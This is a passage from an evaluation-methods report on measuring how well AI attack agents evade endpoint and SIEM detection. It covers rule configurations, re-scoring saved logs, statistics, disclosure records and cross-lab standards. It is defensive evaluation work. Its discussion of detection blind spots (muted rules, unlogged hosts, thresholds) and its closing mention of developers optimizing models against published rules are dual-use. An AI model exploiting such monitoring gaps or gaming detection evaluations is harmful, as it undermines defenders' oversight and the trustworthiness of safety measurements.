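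If the reference attack's results do change, repeating the affected runs is safer than scaling the agents' scores by the same proportion. Suppose the reference attack raised 40 alerts on Monday and 60 on Thursday, while agent A raised 20 on Monday and agent B raised 30 on Thursday. Dividing by the reference count makes the agents look equally noisy. But the vendor may have updated a detection that the reference attack triggers and agent B never does, in which case B really was noisier.

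Mixing the agents' runs helps as well. In the example below, the two agents behave identically and would each raise 100 alerts on a fresh range, but leftover state adds ten alerts with every run:

| Order of the runs | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A B B B B | 115 | 155 |
| A B A B A B A B | 130 | 140 |
| A B B A A B B A | 135 | 135 |

Testing all of A's runs first makes B look 35% noisier when it isn't. The last order completely cancels a steady drift but not every sudden change, and it doesn't help if one agent leaves much more behind than the other, so the assessor still needs the reset and the reference attack.

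### Tracing each alert to a cause

After each run, the assessor should label every alert with the rule or vendor component that raised it, or "unknown" if neither is clear. Microsoft says Defender's alert records provide some of this information, including the product and detection technology behind each alert. Incidents that attack disruption has acted on also get their own tag. If a product reports only "suspicious behavior," many alerts may have to be labeled unknown, and guessing their source would hide that.

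The label shows what raised the alert but not whether the attacker caused it. For that, the assessor has to compare the product's records with a log of what the agent did:

| Agent's log | Product's records | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action succeeded | Alert for the process the agent used | Detected |
| Action succeeded | No alert | Missed, or hidden by a reporting limit |
| Action failed | Block on that process | Blocked |
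| Action failed | No block | Unreported block, or an ordinary error |
| No matching action | Alert | False alert, or a delayed record |

The log should come from the system that carries out the agent's commands, because the agent's own description of its work can be incomplete or wrong. It should record the time, computer, account and process for each action. A matching process is much stronger evidence than a matching time alone, as the credential-theft rule showed.

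When the search tool's records are limited, an assessor can also check the log of attack surface reduction events that Windows keeps on each computer. Microsoft describes the hourly limit only for its search tool, so the local log may contain events that the tool leaves out. Prinos and Brush collected local logs for firewall and application-control events because Defender didn't reliably forward them. Collecting logs from every computer takes more work, but an assessor can try it on one computer first to see whether the counts differ.

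### Leaving the vendor's layer on or switching it off

Like detect-only mode, switching off automatic responses lets the agent finish its attack. It also gives two agents the same opportunity, because leftover alerts can't lock one out early. The results are easier to repeat, and the whole attack can be re-scored later, whereas no one can reconstruct the actions a contained agent didn't get to take.

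The case for leaving them on is that companies use the product this way. Microsoft recommends full automation, and the vendor's layer produced nearly all the blocks that Prinos and Brush counted. They left the layer on because switching it off could make an agent look far more successful than it would be against a real customer. But they switched off Defender's cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft updates it independently, so their configuration was still a compromise.

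As a middle course, the assessor can opt out of Defender's automatic responses through Microsoft's support process and still receive alerts. This suits a comparison between agents, but Microsoft can still change the models that raise those alerts, so the assessor still needs the reference attack.

When the question is about a particular organization, such as the regional hospital, the assessor should leave the vendor's layer on if the hospital would have it on. The assessor can then report, for each run, whether anything raised a counted alert and whether an automatic response stopped the agent. Over a weekend, an automatic response may be the only one the hospital has.

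An assessor with enough time should run both settings, plus a few runs with the product removed. AMTSO suggests the same three-way comparison for measuring a product's effect on an agent's ordinary work. The runs without the product show whether the agent can complete the attack at all. Suppose the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs with no product, eight of ten with alerts only, and two of ten with automatic responses on. The drop from nine to eight could easily be chance, while the drop to two suggests that containment accounts for most of the protection. If the agent had succeeded in only two runs without the product, a low success rate with containment on would be weak evidence of Defender's effect.

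## Scoring the same attack runs under several configurations

Testing ten attacks under each of three product settings takes 30 runs per agent, and those settings are only a small part of the detection configuration. Many of the other choices don't affect the attack. If a product only raises alerts and the agent never sees them, muting a rule or raising the severity threshold doesn't change what the agent does. The assessor can record each run once, apply many configurations to the saved telemetry, and report how much the scores vary.

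### From saved logs to a table of scores

The assessor should save the telemetry as well as the alerts. Saved alerts are enough for removing a rule or raising the threshold, but adding a rule requires the original events. Kern and colleagues published complete packet captures, host logs and alerts from StealthCup, so another lab can score those attacks with rules written later. Nyberg and colleagues published their Wazuh events along with logs of what the attacker and the simulated users did, which helps a reader work out who caused each alert.

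Several free tools apply rules to stored logs. Zircolite runs Sigma rules on saved Windows event logs, Linux audit logs, and files in general formats such as JSON and CSV. rsigma (2026) checks JSON events against a folder of Sigma rules. For network traffic, Suricata can read a saved packet capture.

These tools don't always give the same results. Velociraptor's *Windows.EventLogs.Hayabusa* documents one of several ways to use the rules of Hayabusa, a program that searches Windows event logs for signs of attack. It warns that these ways use different engines, rule versions and filters, and that equivalent coverage isn't guaranteed. An assessor who scores one configuration with one tool and the next with another may end up measuring differences between the tools. It is safer to use one tool and version throughout, and to start by recreating the configuration that was live during the runs.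 If the live SIEM raised 40 alerts from a rule and the tool raises 31 from the same logs, the assessor needs to find out why before trusting any other result.

The output is a table with one row for each run and one column for each rule, where each cell holds the number of alerts. A configuration then decides which columns count:

counted alerts (run, configuration) = sum over rules of (include × alerts)

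"Include" is 1 if the rule is on, its severity reaches the threshold and it isn't suppressed, and 0 otherwise. A configuration's stealth score is the share of runs whose total is zero. Once the table exists, scoring another hundred configurations takes seconds.

Some settings can't be scored with a sum alone. To test an exclusion for one account, the assessor has to know which account set off each alert. If a new configuration changes the window of a rule that counts failed logins over ten minutes, the assessor has to rerun the rule over the events in their original order. The same is true for a SIEM that adds up points.

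### Two agents that trade places

This example uses two new invented agents, again called A and B. In every run, A performs one network scan, six remote-administration actions and four unusual requests for tickets, the temporary passes that a Windows network gives to logged-in users. B performs three scans and one credential dump, a bulk theft of stored passwords. Each action triggers exactly one rule.

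| Rule | Severity | Alerts per run, A | Alerts per run, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential dump | High | 0 | 1 |
| Scan | Medium | 1 | 3 |
| Remote administration | Medium | 6 | 0 |
| Unusual ticket request | Low | 4 | 0 |

Here are four ways to count the same runs:

| Configuration | A | B | Quieter agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, every severity | 11 | 4 | B |
| Medium and above | 7 | 4 | B |
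| Medium and above, remote-administration rule muted | 1 | 4 | A |
| High only | 0 | 1 | A |

Two assessors could rank A and B differently without either making a mistake. One who published only the second row would report that B is clearly quieter. Another who had muted the remote-administration rule, because the helpdesk triggers it all day, would report that A is quieter by four to one.

Most of this would not show in the share of runs without a counted alert. Both agents score 0% on that measure in the first three rows, and in the last row A scores 100% while B stays at 0%.

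Some configuration changes affect all agents alike. Suppose a fifth rule, rated medium, fires once on the login that both agents start with. Switching it on raises their alert counts from 7 and 4 to 8 and 5, but the gap between them is still three alerts. Statisticians call this a main effect. It doesn't help decide which agent is quieter, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that wants to know whether it would notice an attack.

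Muting the remote-administration rule is another matter, because it takes six alerts from A and none from B. When the effect of a configuration depends on the agent like this, statisticians call it an interaction. The assessor can measure it by comparing the gap between the agents under two configurations:

interaction = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂) = (7 − 4) − (1 − 4) = 6

A result of zero means that both agents' alert counts changed by the same amount. If the two brackets have opposite signs, as here, the agents' order has reversed. An interaction can also occur without a reversal. For example, raising the threshold from low to medium removes four of A's alerts and none of B's, but B is still the quieter agent.

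The size of an interaction between agent and configuration also depends on whether the agents' alert counts are compared by difference or by ratio. If a configuration change halves both agents' counts, the difference shrinks but the ratio stays the same, so only the difference shows an interaction. A reversal in which agent triggers more alerts shows up in both measures, which is a good reason to look for reversals first.

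Averaging over configurations is a bad way to compare the agents. Across the second and third rows, A averages (7 + 1) / 2 = 4 alerts and B also averages 4. A reader who saw only the averages would think the agents behaved alike, but scanning is the only kind of action they share.

With more than two agents, the assessor can count how many pairs change order. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the political leanings of five AI models, checking for each of the ten pairs whether the model that scores higher in English also scores higher in another language. Because two models with very similar scores may swap places by chance from one run to the next, the paper separately reports the reversals that appear under both the official and the machine-translated version of a language. The assessor could similarly have two people tune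 the rules independently and trust a reversal only if it appears under both sets of rules.

Nyberg and colleagues' tests of automated defenders provide a real example of changing the scoring after the runs. Each defender's original score was the sum of attack and disruption costs. Two defenders learned by trial and error in a simulation, one of them with false and missed alerts. The table gives average costs against the more direct attacker, with simulated users on the network. The last column is a new calculation from the published averages that counts the attacker's successes four times as much.

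| Defender | Attack cost | Disruption cost | Total | Total with attack cost × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 11,532 |
| Acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 13,962 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 17,510 |
| Trained on imperfect alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 10,777 |

With equal weights, the defender that does nothing ranks first. If attacks count four times as much, the defender trained on imperfect alerts ranks first, and if only attacks count, the defender trained on perfect alerts ranks first. Nyberg and colleagues tried a range of weights themselves and also found that the best defender depended on the weights.

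However, recalculating scores with new weights can't show what a defender trained for those weights would have done. Similarly, re-scoring an attacker's runs shows only how the recorded behavior would have scored under another configuration. A different agent, or the same one with different instructions, might have behaved differently under that configuration.

### Finding the rule that decides the result

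Once the assessor has found a reversal, the next job is to find out which rules cause it. The simplest method is to remove one rule at a time and recalculate. Starting from medium and above:

| Rule removed | A | B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Scan | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Credential dump | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Remote administration | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The conclusion that B is quieter depends entirely on the remote-administration rule, so the assessor can focus on whether that rule fired on the agent's own actions and whether the organization in question would keep it on. This is much less work than reviewing a whole rule set.

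Removing rules one at a time can miss cases where the order depends on two rules together. With every severity counted, the score is 11 to 4. Removing the remote-administration rule makes it 5 to 4, which still leaves B ahead, and no other single removal changes the order either. Removing the ticket rule as well makes the score 1 to 4, which reverses the order. A set of 60 rules has 1,770 pairs, and a computer can test them quickly from a saved table, so the assessor may as well test them all.

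Overlapping rules cause a similar problem when the score is the share of runs without an alert. If three rules match the same PsExec command, removing any one of them leaves the run detected, so each rule looks unimportant. The assessor should also remove all the rules for one behavior together.

A rule whose removal doesn't change these agents' results may still be the only one that catches the next model. The assessor can use rule removal to explain a result, but shouldn't use it to decide which rules to keep.

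### Which configurations belong in the comparison

Psychologists have faced the same problem, since they too make many small decisions between collecting data and reporting a result. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers run their analysis under every reasonable combination of these decisions and report all the results.

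Steegen et al. used the example of a published pair of studies on whether fertility affects how religious women are. The original researchers had found that the effect differed between single women and women in relationships, with a p-value of 0.012 in the first study. (A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.) Steegen et al. listed five decisions behind that result, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. They took alternatives for these decisions from the original researchers' other papers where they could. Combining the alternatives gave 120 versions of the data, and only 7 produced a significant result.

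The second study had 210 versions, of which 88 (42%) gave a significant result on religiosity. A grid of all 210 showed that the result depended heavily on how the researchers classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner", which could mean single or not. A clearer question would have removed that decision and cut the number of versions to 70.

The two agents make a smaller grid, with three thresholds and the remote-administration rule either on or muted. Each cell gives A's alerts, then B's, then the quieter agent:

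| Threshold | Rule on | Rule muted |
|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 11 to 4 (B) | 5 to 4 (B) |
| Medium and above | 7 to 4 (B) | 1 to 4 (A) |
| High only | 0 to 1 (A) | 0 to 1 (A) |

The grid shows that muting the rule reverses the order only at the medium threshold, which the earlier list of four configurations didn't show. The ticket alerts keep A behind at the low threshold, and at the high threshold the rule wasn't counted even before it was muted.

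A is quieter in three of the six cells. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) warns against reading such a count as odds, because how often a result appears depends on which analyses someone chose to include. If the assessor added ten slight variations of the configuration in which A wins 1 to 4, A would be quieter in 13 of 16 cells, with nothing new learned about the agents. The two cells in the bottom row are also the same result counted twice. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, recommends reporting how similar the versions of the data are, because near-duplicates can make a finding look more robust than it is.

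The more serious objection is that a multiverse can include many unreasonable choices. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out how quickly these accumulate. Five decisions with two options each make 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better for each decision, only one combination in 32, or 3%, is fully justified. With three options each, the share is 0.4%. The sensible results may then be hard to find among hundreds of bad ones, while the number of combinations makes the analysis look thorough.

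An assessor could easily generate a thousand detection rule configurations, most of which no organization would run, and report that the stealth score is "anywhere from 0% to 100%", which would be true but nearly useless.

Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest sorting decisions into three kinds. If the options are interchangeable, all of them belong in the comparison. If one option is better for a stated reason, the others should be left out. If nobody knows which of these is true, the researcher can include all the options but should call the analysis exploratory.

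The regional hospital's IT team can read about six alerts a day, and its own updates set off the remote-administration rule 40 times every morning. The team can't keep that rule on and also read medium alerts, which rules out the first two cells in the "rule on" column. Suppose that ordinary software also triggers the ticket rule ten times a day. That rules out the low threshold too. The remaining configurations give 1 to 4 and 0 to 1. A is quieter in both, so the answer for the hospital doesn't depend on which of them it uses.

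A large bank might reach the opposite conclusion from the same runs. Its engineers can exclude the few accounts that run updates and keep the rule on for everyone else. If the agent uses an account that isn't excluded, the score is 7 to 4 and B is quieter.

The hospital example also shows why the assessor should judge whole configurations rather than each setting separately. Reading medium alerts is reasonable, and so is leaving the remote-administration rule on, but the hospital can't do both. Short and colleagues make the same point about statistical choices that are each defensible but don't work together.

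Results from configurations that measure different things should go in separate tables. For example, one configuration might measure whether any rule fired and another whether an alert came early enough to stop the attack, and there is no reason to expect the two results to agree.

Fixing a single configuration before the first run prevents the assessor from picking a favorite afterwards. But Steegen et al. note that the result still comes from one of several reasonable choices, and readers can't see what the others would have given. Short and colleagues advise registering the whole set of configurations in advance. Otherwise someone can quietly drop any that gave an unwelcome result.

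People will dispute even an honest list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that analyzed the same surveys of teenagers in this way. One concluded that the link between digital technology and well-being was small. The other disputed some of the choices, looked specifically at girls' use of social media, and found a substantial negative link. If an assessor publishes the table of runs by rules, anyone who disagrees can score the runs their own way.

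### How much ten runs can show

Real agents vary from run to run, although the example so far has treated every run as identical. With only a few runs, the results can depend heavily on chance.

Suppose that an agent completes ten runs without a single counted alert. Its stealth score is 100%, but that doesn't mean its true detection rate is zero. If each run has an independent probability p of detection, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

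p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. An agent that a defender would catch in one attack out of four could still produce a perfect score in ten runs. The bound falls slowly as the number of runs grows:

| Runs, none with a counted alert | True detection rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Scoring the same runs under more configurations doesn't increase the sample size. Ten runs under six configurations give 60 scores, but the agent attacked only ten times. Short and colleagues warn against treating analyses of the same data as independent samples, because they repeatedly test the same variation. They also distinguish uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to having several defensible methods. A stealth report needs both. If an agent evades detection in all ten runs under all six configurations, its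 scores show no spread between configurations, but its true detection rate could still be 26% under each.

Chance can also produce a false reversal. Suppose each agent has ten runs and, counting only high alerts, A is never detected and B is detected twice. This is weak evidence that A is stealthier, because if the agents were equally easy to detect, two detections among 20 runs would both fall on the same agent 47% of the time. If B had been detected in five runs, the chance of all five falling on the same agent would be about 3%, so the result would be much harder to attribute to chance.

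For more complicated scores, the assessor can use the bootstrap. A program draws ten runs at random from each agent's ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores under every configuration. After a few thousand rounds, the assessor can see how often the reversal still appears. The program must keep each run's scores together, since they come from one attack. If an agent has no detections, every draw will also contain none, so the bootstrap is no use and the assessor needs the 26% bound instead.

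### When the saved runs are not enough

Re-scoring assumes that the agent would have done the same things under the other configuration. That assumption fails if the product blocked something. If it stopped the agent at step 5 of 12, for example, the saved telemetry contains no data on steps 6 to 12, so no set of rules can show whether those steps would have been detected. The assessor can still re-score the first five steps, as long as the report states that the result covers only those steps.

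Scoring the same attack run under several configurations is harder when the defender responds, because the response may change the logs as well as the attack. In an early version of their experiment, Nyberg and colleagues let the defender isolate a computer from the rest of the network. This also stopped the computer from sending its alerts to the SIEM, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. Their published software can replay saved events to a defender, but the defender's actions have no effect during the replay.

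A third problem arises when agents can see the alerts, because they may change their behavior in response. StealthCup's teams watched their alerts almost live, and the organizers had planted bait files that triggered an alert when opened. The bait worked in earlier runs, but Kern and colleagues report that attackers seem to have avoided the files later. If someone re-scores the later runs with the bait alert switched off, the logs still come from attackers who avoided the files because of that alert. Without it, they might have opened the files and perhaps triggered other alerts.

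Finally, the logs may be incomplete. The computer from which Nyberg and colleagues' attacker started was supposed to run Wazuh's monitoring software, but didn't because of a technical mistake that nobody noticed during the evaluation. Any rule that depends on that software will find nothing on that machine. In the table of runs by rules, this gap looks like perfect stealth, so the assessor should enter "no data" instead of zero.

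The assessor can leave alerts from vendor-run detection out of the count, but usually can't work out which alerts the vendor's software would have raised under different settings.

### A small crossed design

In all these cases the assessor needs new runs, and a crossed design, in which every agent faces every configuration, is best. If agent A faces only one configuration and agent B only the other, the assessor can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the agent or the configuration.

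Only settings that can change the attack need live runs. An assessor might test two agents under two such settings, alerts only and automatic responses on, for four combinations in total. Each block of the experiment runs every combination once in random order, with a full reset between runs, so a vendor update halfway through the experiment affects all four about equally. Thresholds and muted rules don't need separate runs, because the assessor can re-score the telemetry recorded under each combination. With automatic responses on, the re-scored results describe only an attack that faced those same responses.

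Here are invented results from ten blocks. The numbers are the runs in which the agent reached its goal without a counted alert:

| Agent | Alerts only | Automatic responses on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A does better with alerts only, and B does better when the product fights back. The interaction is (80 − 50) − (30 − 50) = 50 percentage points, which sounds decisive. Unfortunately, it combines the sampling error of all four cells:

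standard error = √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 10) ≈ 0.29

The 95% interval is roughly 50 ± 58 points, so even this large reversal could be chance. At the same percentages, the interval would exclude zero with about 14 runs in each cell, or 56 in total, and a smaller interaction would need far more. If each attack takes two hours and the range needs half an hour to settle, 56 runs take 140 hours, or nearly six days of continuous running.

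Nyberg and colleagues show that such an experiment is feasible. They ran 134 two-hour episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Before each episode, they randomly chose how the attacker would behave, whether simulated users were present and which of three less important computers to remove. They used analysis of variance, a standard method for separating the effects of several factors. The attacker's behavior mattered most, and the choice of removed computers made no significant difference for any defender. An assessor with limited time could run a small pilot to find factors that seem to have little effect and hold them fixed in the main experiment, although a small pilot can miss a real effect.

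For several rounds, a fault stopped the researchers' attacker from working properly, and they credited their defenders with holding it off. They discovered the fault only when they compared these defenders with one that did nothing. From then on, they began each day by running the attacker with no defender to check that it still worked. A stealth test needs the same check, because an agent that fails to attack raises few or no alerts and could get a perfect score.

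## Recording and standardizing the detection configuration

Re-scored runs and crossed designs are useful to other people only if researchers record the detection configuration. When one lab tested last year's model and another tested this year's, readers need both labs' configurations, not just product names, to judge whether the newer model is really quieter. Companies and institutes that test security products have faced the same problem for years, and some of their practices are worth copying.

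### What product testers disclose

In MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, vendors can change their product's settings after the test has begun, and MITRE labels any detection that depended on such a change a "configuration change". According to the definitions quoted by the security company NSFOCUS, proof of such a detection in 2018 was supposed to include the reason for the change, how the vendor made it, and how a customer could ask for it. In 2019, MITRE split the label to separate changes that only displayed data the product had already collected from changes to what the product could detect.

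The label lets readers discount detections that a customer wouldn't have had on the first day. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for the rounds up to 2022 by calculating, of the attack steps visible to each product, the share that needed neither a configuration change nor a delay. In the 2020 round, SentinelOne's product scored close to 100%, while those of OpenText and Deep Instinct scored about 60%. In its own summary figures, MITRE counts detections equally whether or not they involved a change or delay.

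Labeling detections made after a configuration change only helps if people repeat the label when they cite the results. MITRE (2025) released its latest results in December 2025, and ESET says vendors in that round could adjust their products after a first run. Sophos advertises 100% detection of 90 sub-steps and explains in a footnote that the figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run. Trend Micro also presents its main results as "after configuration change". Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* argues that such detections should be treated as information only, because a real security team can't try again on the same attack. Palo Alto Networks competes with these vendors, but its argument is sound, and it applies equally to an assessor who adds rules after watching an agent.

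AV-Comparatives goes further and publishes the settings. For Bitdefender, an appendix lists each relevant setting that differed from the default. For example, inspection of encrypted web traffic was on, and protection of LSASS was off. The LSASS setting matters to anyone planning to test an agent that steals passwords from LSASS. But to reconstruct the whole configuration, a reader also has to find out what the defaults were in version 8.26.

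The Polish lab AVLab describes its settings more loosely. *Detailed EDR_XDR Solutions Overview* (2026), its report on CrowdStrike's product, states that the first phase ran in detect-only mode and the second under the default Windows policy. It also describes the settings as defaults "with a possible extension" of the telemetry, so readers can't tell whether the lab extended the telemetry for this product.

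AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to notify vendors, before the test, of a plan that states which configurations they will apply. Vendors who take part formally must disclose any important difference between the product they submit and the one customers get, to prevent a "golden sample" built to do well in tests. They can also audit their product's configuration. Testing a misconfigured product, or one with features disabled, counts as unfair unless the plan allowed it.

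The final report must give product versions, a detailed method and a reference to the plan. However, the plan records what the tester meant to do, which may differ from what they did. AMTSO's *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020) provides a form for the plan, but using it doesn't guarantee clear answers. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) follows the template, yet it says in one section that malware signatures are updated once a day and in another that they are updated once an hour.

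AMTSO's rules are also a poor fit for stealth tests because they mainly protect vendors from unfair results. When the test subject is an AI model, the product's vendor may have no one watching, and a badly configured product makes the model look stealthier.

Guidance from outside product testing is less specific. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, covers how developers built and scored a test, how they prompted the model and what they compared it with. An assessor could report how they counted alerts as part of the scoring, but STREAM has no item for a defender's rules or suppressions. A 2007 guide to intrusion detection systems from NIST, the US standards agency, is more relevant because it covers thresholds, lists of exempted hosts and alert settings. But NIST wrote it for organizations that run these systems, so it doesn't explain how to report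 a test.

### The disclosure record

The record below has twelve fields. An asterisk marks the seven to publish even when space is short.

| Field | What to write down | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version and license tier* | The exact build of each product and what the license includes | The agent "evaded" a feature that the lab hadn't bought |
| Rule source and revision* | The collection, its release and any conversion tool | Two releases with the same name contain the same rules |
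| Rules enabled* | A list of the rules that were on and that the lab made fire | Every installed rule was working |
| Local edits | The text of each rule that the lab added or changed | A rule with a familiar name behaves as usual |
| Thresholds | Counts, time windows and point totals inside the rules | A slow agent was a careful one |
| Suppressions* | Each muted rule, host, user or program, with the reason | Silence from a muted account was stealth |
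| Log sources | Which logs arrived, from which computers | Missing logs were successful evasion |
| Blocking or detect-only mode* | The mode of each component | An agent that the product stopped early was a quiet one |
| Vendor components | Which were on, and the date of their detection content | A vendor's update was a model's improvement |
| Benign activity and false alerts per day* | What ran, for how long, and what it set off | A working team could live with these settings |
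| Who tuned the rules, and when | Names or roles, dates, and any attack data they had seen | Rules fitted to one agent were a fair test of another |
| Which alerts counted* | The criterion, the unit, and how the lab matched alerts to actions | Two "detection rates" measured the same thing |

Recording exact builds for the first field is already normal practice. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight products with version numbers as precise as Microsoft's 4.18.26070.9.

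Published results often go wrong on the last field. According to Shen and colleagues, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of MITRE's 2020 round. Of the 174 sub-steps that made up those steps, the product missed 22 and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm, which leaves alarms on 64, or 37%. In 2026, AVLab rated CrowdStrike's product "Full" on all seven steps of the first phase, although only three raised an alert. Each result is defensible for its own unit and criterion, but would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean alerts per action.

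Here is an invented record for a test that represents the regional hospital:

```yaml
product: ExampleEDR 8.2.1 (business license), ExampleSIEM 5.4       # minimum
rule_source: SigmaHQ Core+, release r2026-04-01                     # minimum
rules_enabled: all but 3, each confirmed to fire (rules.csv)        # minimum
local_edits: network-scan rule limited to servers (edits.txt)
thresholds: failed logins, 10 in 10 minutes; others in rules.csv
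suppressions: 3 rules off; PsExec rule muted for update account     # minimum
log_sources: 18 Windows computers; nothing from 2 Linux servers
mode: detect-only                                                   # minimum
vendor_components: cloud detection on, automatic response off,
  content frozen on 1 August 2026
benign_activity: 10 days, 17 false alerts; 5.5 a day when scaled    # minimum
  to the hospital's 400 computers
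tuning: two lab engineers, August 2026, no attack data seen
alerts_counted: medium and above, matched to the agent's processes  # minimum
```

A skeptical reader can do a lot with this. If the agent took over the update account, its PsExec commands were invisible by design. If it spent most of its time on the Linux servers, nobody was recording it. (When the agent touched a computer that sent no logs, the log sources belong in the minimum too.)

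A single extra false alert could push the estimate of 5.5 a day above the six alerts that the hospital's IT team can read. Suppose that 15 of the 17 false alerts came from central servers and two from ordinary computers, whose count the lab multiplied by 20. The total is 15 + 40 = 55 in ten days. One more alert from an ordinary computer would have made it 75, or 7.5 a day, which is more than the team can read. Publishing both the raw and the scaled count shows readers how little data the estimate is based on.

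In a paper's main text, the minimum fits in two sentences: "We used ExampleEDR 8.2.1 (business license) in detect-only mode and ExampleSIEM 5.4 with SigmaHQ Core+ r2026-04-01, with three rules off and one muted for the update account. Ten days of benign activity raised 17 false alerts (5.5 a day when scaled), and we counted alerts of medium severity or above that matched the agent's processes." The full record can go in an appendix or a data file. A short version matters because readers can also have too much data. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret MITRE's results, partly because MITRE publishes so many.

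### Exporting the settings

As much of the record as possible should come directly from the software, because people make mistakes when they fill in forms from memory. One way to do this is to manage the configuration as code. The assessor writes the settings in text files, a program applies them to the range, and a version-control system records every change with its date.

Managing detection configuration as code has worked at a large scale. Garside, in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, describes how Elastic supported 40 defending teams in a British-led military exercise in February 2026. The company managed as code more than 400 integration policies, which control which logs the software collects and how its endpoint protection behaves. Applying the policies from files let all the teams start with the same settings, and changing one line gave every team access to the logs of a second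 network.

The exercise also shows how a brief description of a configuration can leave out settings that affect stealth results. Elastic ran its endpoint software in detect-only mode and installed its full set of prebuilt rules for each team. But it switched off the detection of threats in memory, because that feature finds most of the attackers' implants (the programs that let them control a computer) and would have spoiled the exercise. Towards the end, it let the teams use the endpoint software's full capability. An attacker's stealth scores from the first and last days would therefore be measured against different defenses, even though both could carry the label "Elastic, full prebuilt rules".

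Code is an incomplete record of the detection configuration. Installing a prebuilt rule in Elastic's SIEM doesn't necessarily switch it on, so the assessor needs to export the state of the running system as well as the files. The files may also not explain the settings, so someone who found memory detection disabled in a policy couldn't tell whether it was a mistake, a licensing problem or a deliberate choice. A short comment beside each unusual setting would give the next lab the reason for it.

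The assessor should export the configuration before the first run and again after the last. If the two exports differ, the configuration changed during the test. AV-Comparatives treats a configuration as final once testing starts. Under its policy for tests from 2027 onward, it will generally use the results even if a product blocks something despite its detect-only settings. This is reasonable when the vendor is responsible for the setup. In a stealth test, it would lower or raise the agent's score because of someone else's mistake, so the assessor should note the deviation and repeat the run.

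### Four ways to make studies comparable

A good record of the detection configuration shows readers how two studies differ, but to remove the difference, labs have to agree on a standard configuration in advance.

| What the labs share | What becomes comparable | What still differs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule set | Which agents trigger the same public rules | Log quality, products, realism | Low if the lab saved its telemetry |
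| The three profiles | How far each agent's score depends on the rule selection | What "default" means in each product | Moderate, mostly for tuning |
| An alert budget | Stealth against defenders with equal workloads | Which rules survive the tuning | High, since it needs good benign activity |
| A reference attack | How sensitive each lab's defenses were | Everything the script doesn't do | A few extra runs per study |

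**A shared rule set** is the most direct option. The labs agree on a dated release of a public rule collection, one conversion tool and a list of required logs. Each lab can then apply the set to telemetry it has already saved, in addition to the configuration it used for its main result. The comparison is useful even if no organization runs exactly those rules. The required logs matter as much as the rules, because two labs with the same rules and different logging can still get different scores.

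The three profiles (default, tuned and full) give a range of results instead of a single result. They work best for comparing agents within one product. Default results from different products are nearly useless for comparing agents because the products' default settings differ so much.

**An equal alert budget** comes closest to what a defender cares about, and it resembles the usual way of comparing detectors, which is to fix the false-alarm rate and see how much each one catches. The catch is that labs with different benign activity will tune differently. Suppose two labs use the same three rules and the same budget of 20 false alerts a day:

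| Rule | False alerts a day, lab 1 | False alerts a day, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 30 |
| Q | 5 | 8 |
| R | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 42 |

Lab 1 keeps all three rules. Lab 2 has more active simulated users and mutes P, which leaves 12 alerts a day. An agent that triggers P in every run, and Q or R in half of them, has a stealth score of 0% at Lab 1 and 50% at Lab 2, even though neither lab made a mistake. The budget made the workloads comparable, but labs that want comparable scores also have to use the same benign activity. They should also state the budget per computer, because six alerts a day is a much higher rate per computer on a network of 20 machines than on one of 400.

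**A common reference attack** is a fixed script like the one an assessor runs to notice vendor updates, except that every lab runs the same one. If the script has 20 actions, 12 might raise a counted alert at one lab, where agent A has a stealth score of 70%, and only 4 at another, where agent B scores 90%. The reference results show that B faced defenses that caught a third as much of the same attack, so its higher score doesn't establish that it is stealthier than A.

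Evaluators can't use the reference attack to correct B's score, since an agent may do things that the script doesn't. The script also becomes less useful as it becomes better known, because vendors may write rules specifically for it. AV-Comparatives avoids a similar problem by keeping its harmless test scenarios mostly secret and varying them slightly each time. A reference attack can't vary much without losing its purpose, so it needs a version number and an occasional replacement.

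If labs adopted only one of these, the reference attack would be the easiest to start with, because it works with any product and doesn't require changes to their main test. Adding a shared rule set takes little extra work for a lab that keeps its telemetry, and the two together would cover most comparisons between agents. The alert budget is better saved for questions about a particular organization, where workload matters.

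### What publication could give away

Publishing a configuration can make it less reliable for measuring stealth. The published rules may end up in a model's training data, or the model's developer may optimize against them, deliberately or by choosing whichever version scores best. The model would then score as stealthier against those rules without being any harder for other defenders to detect.

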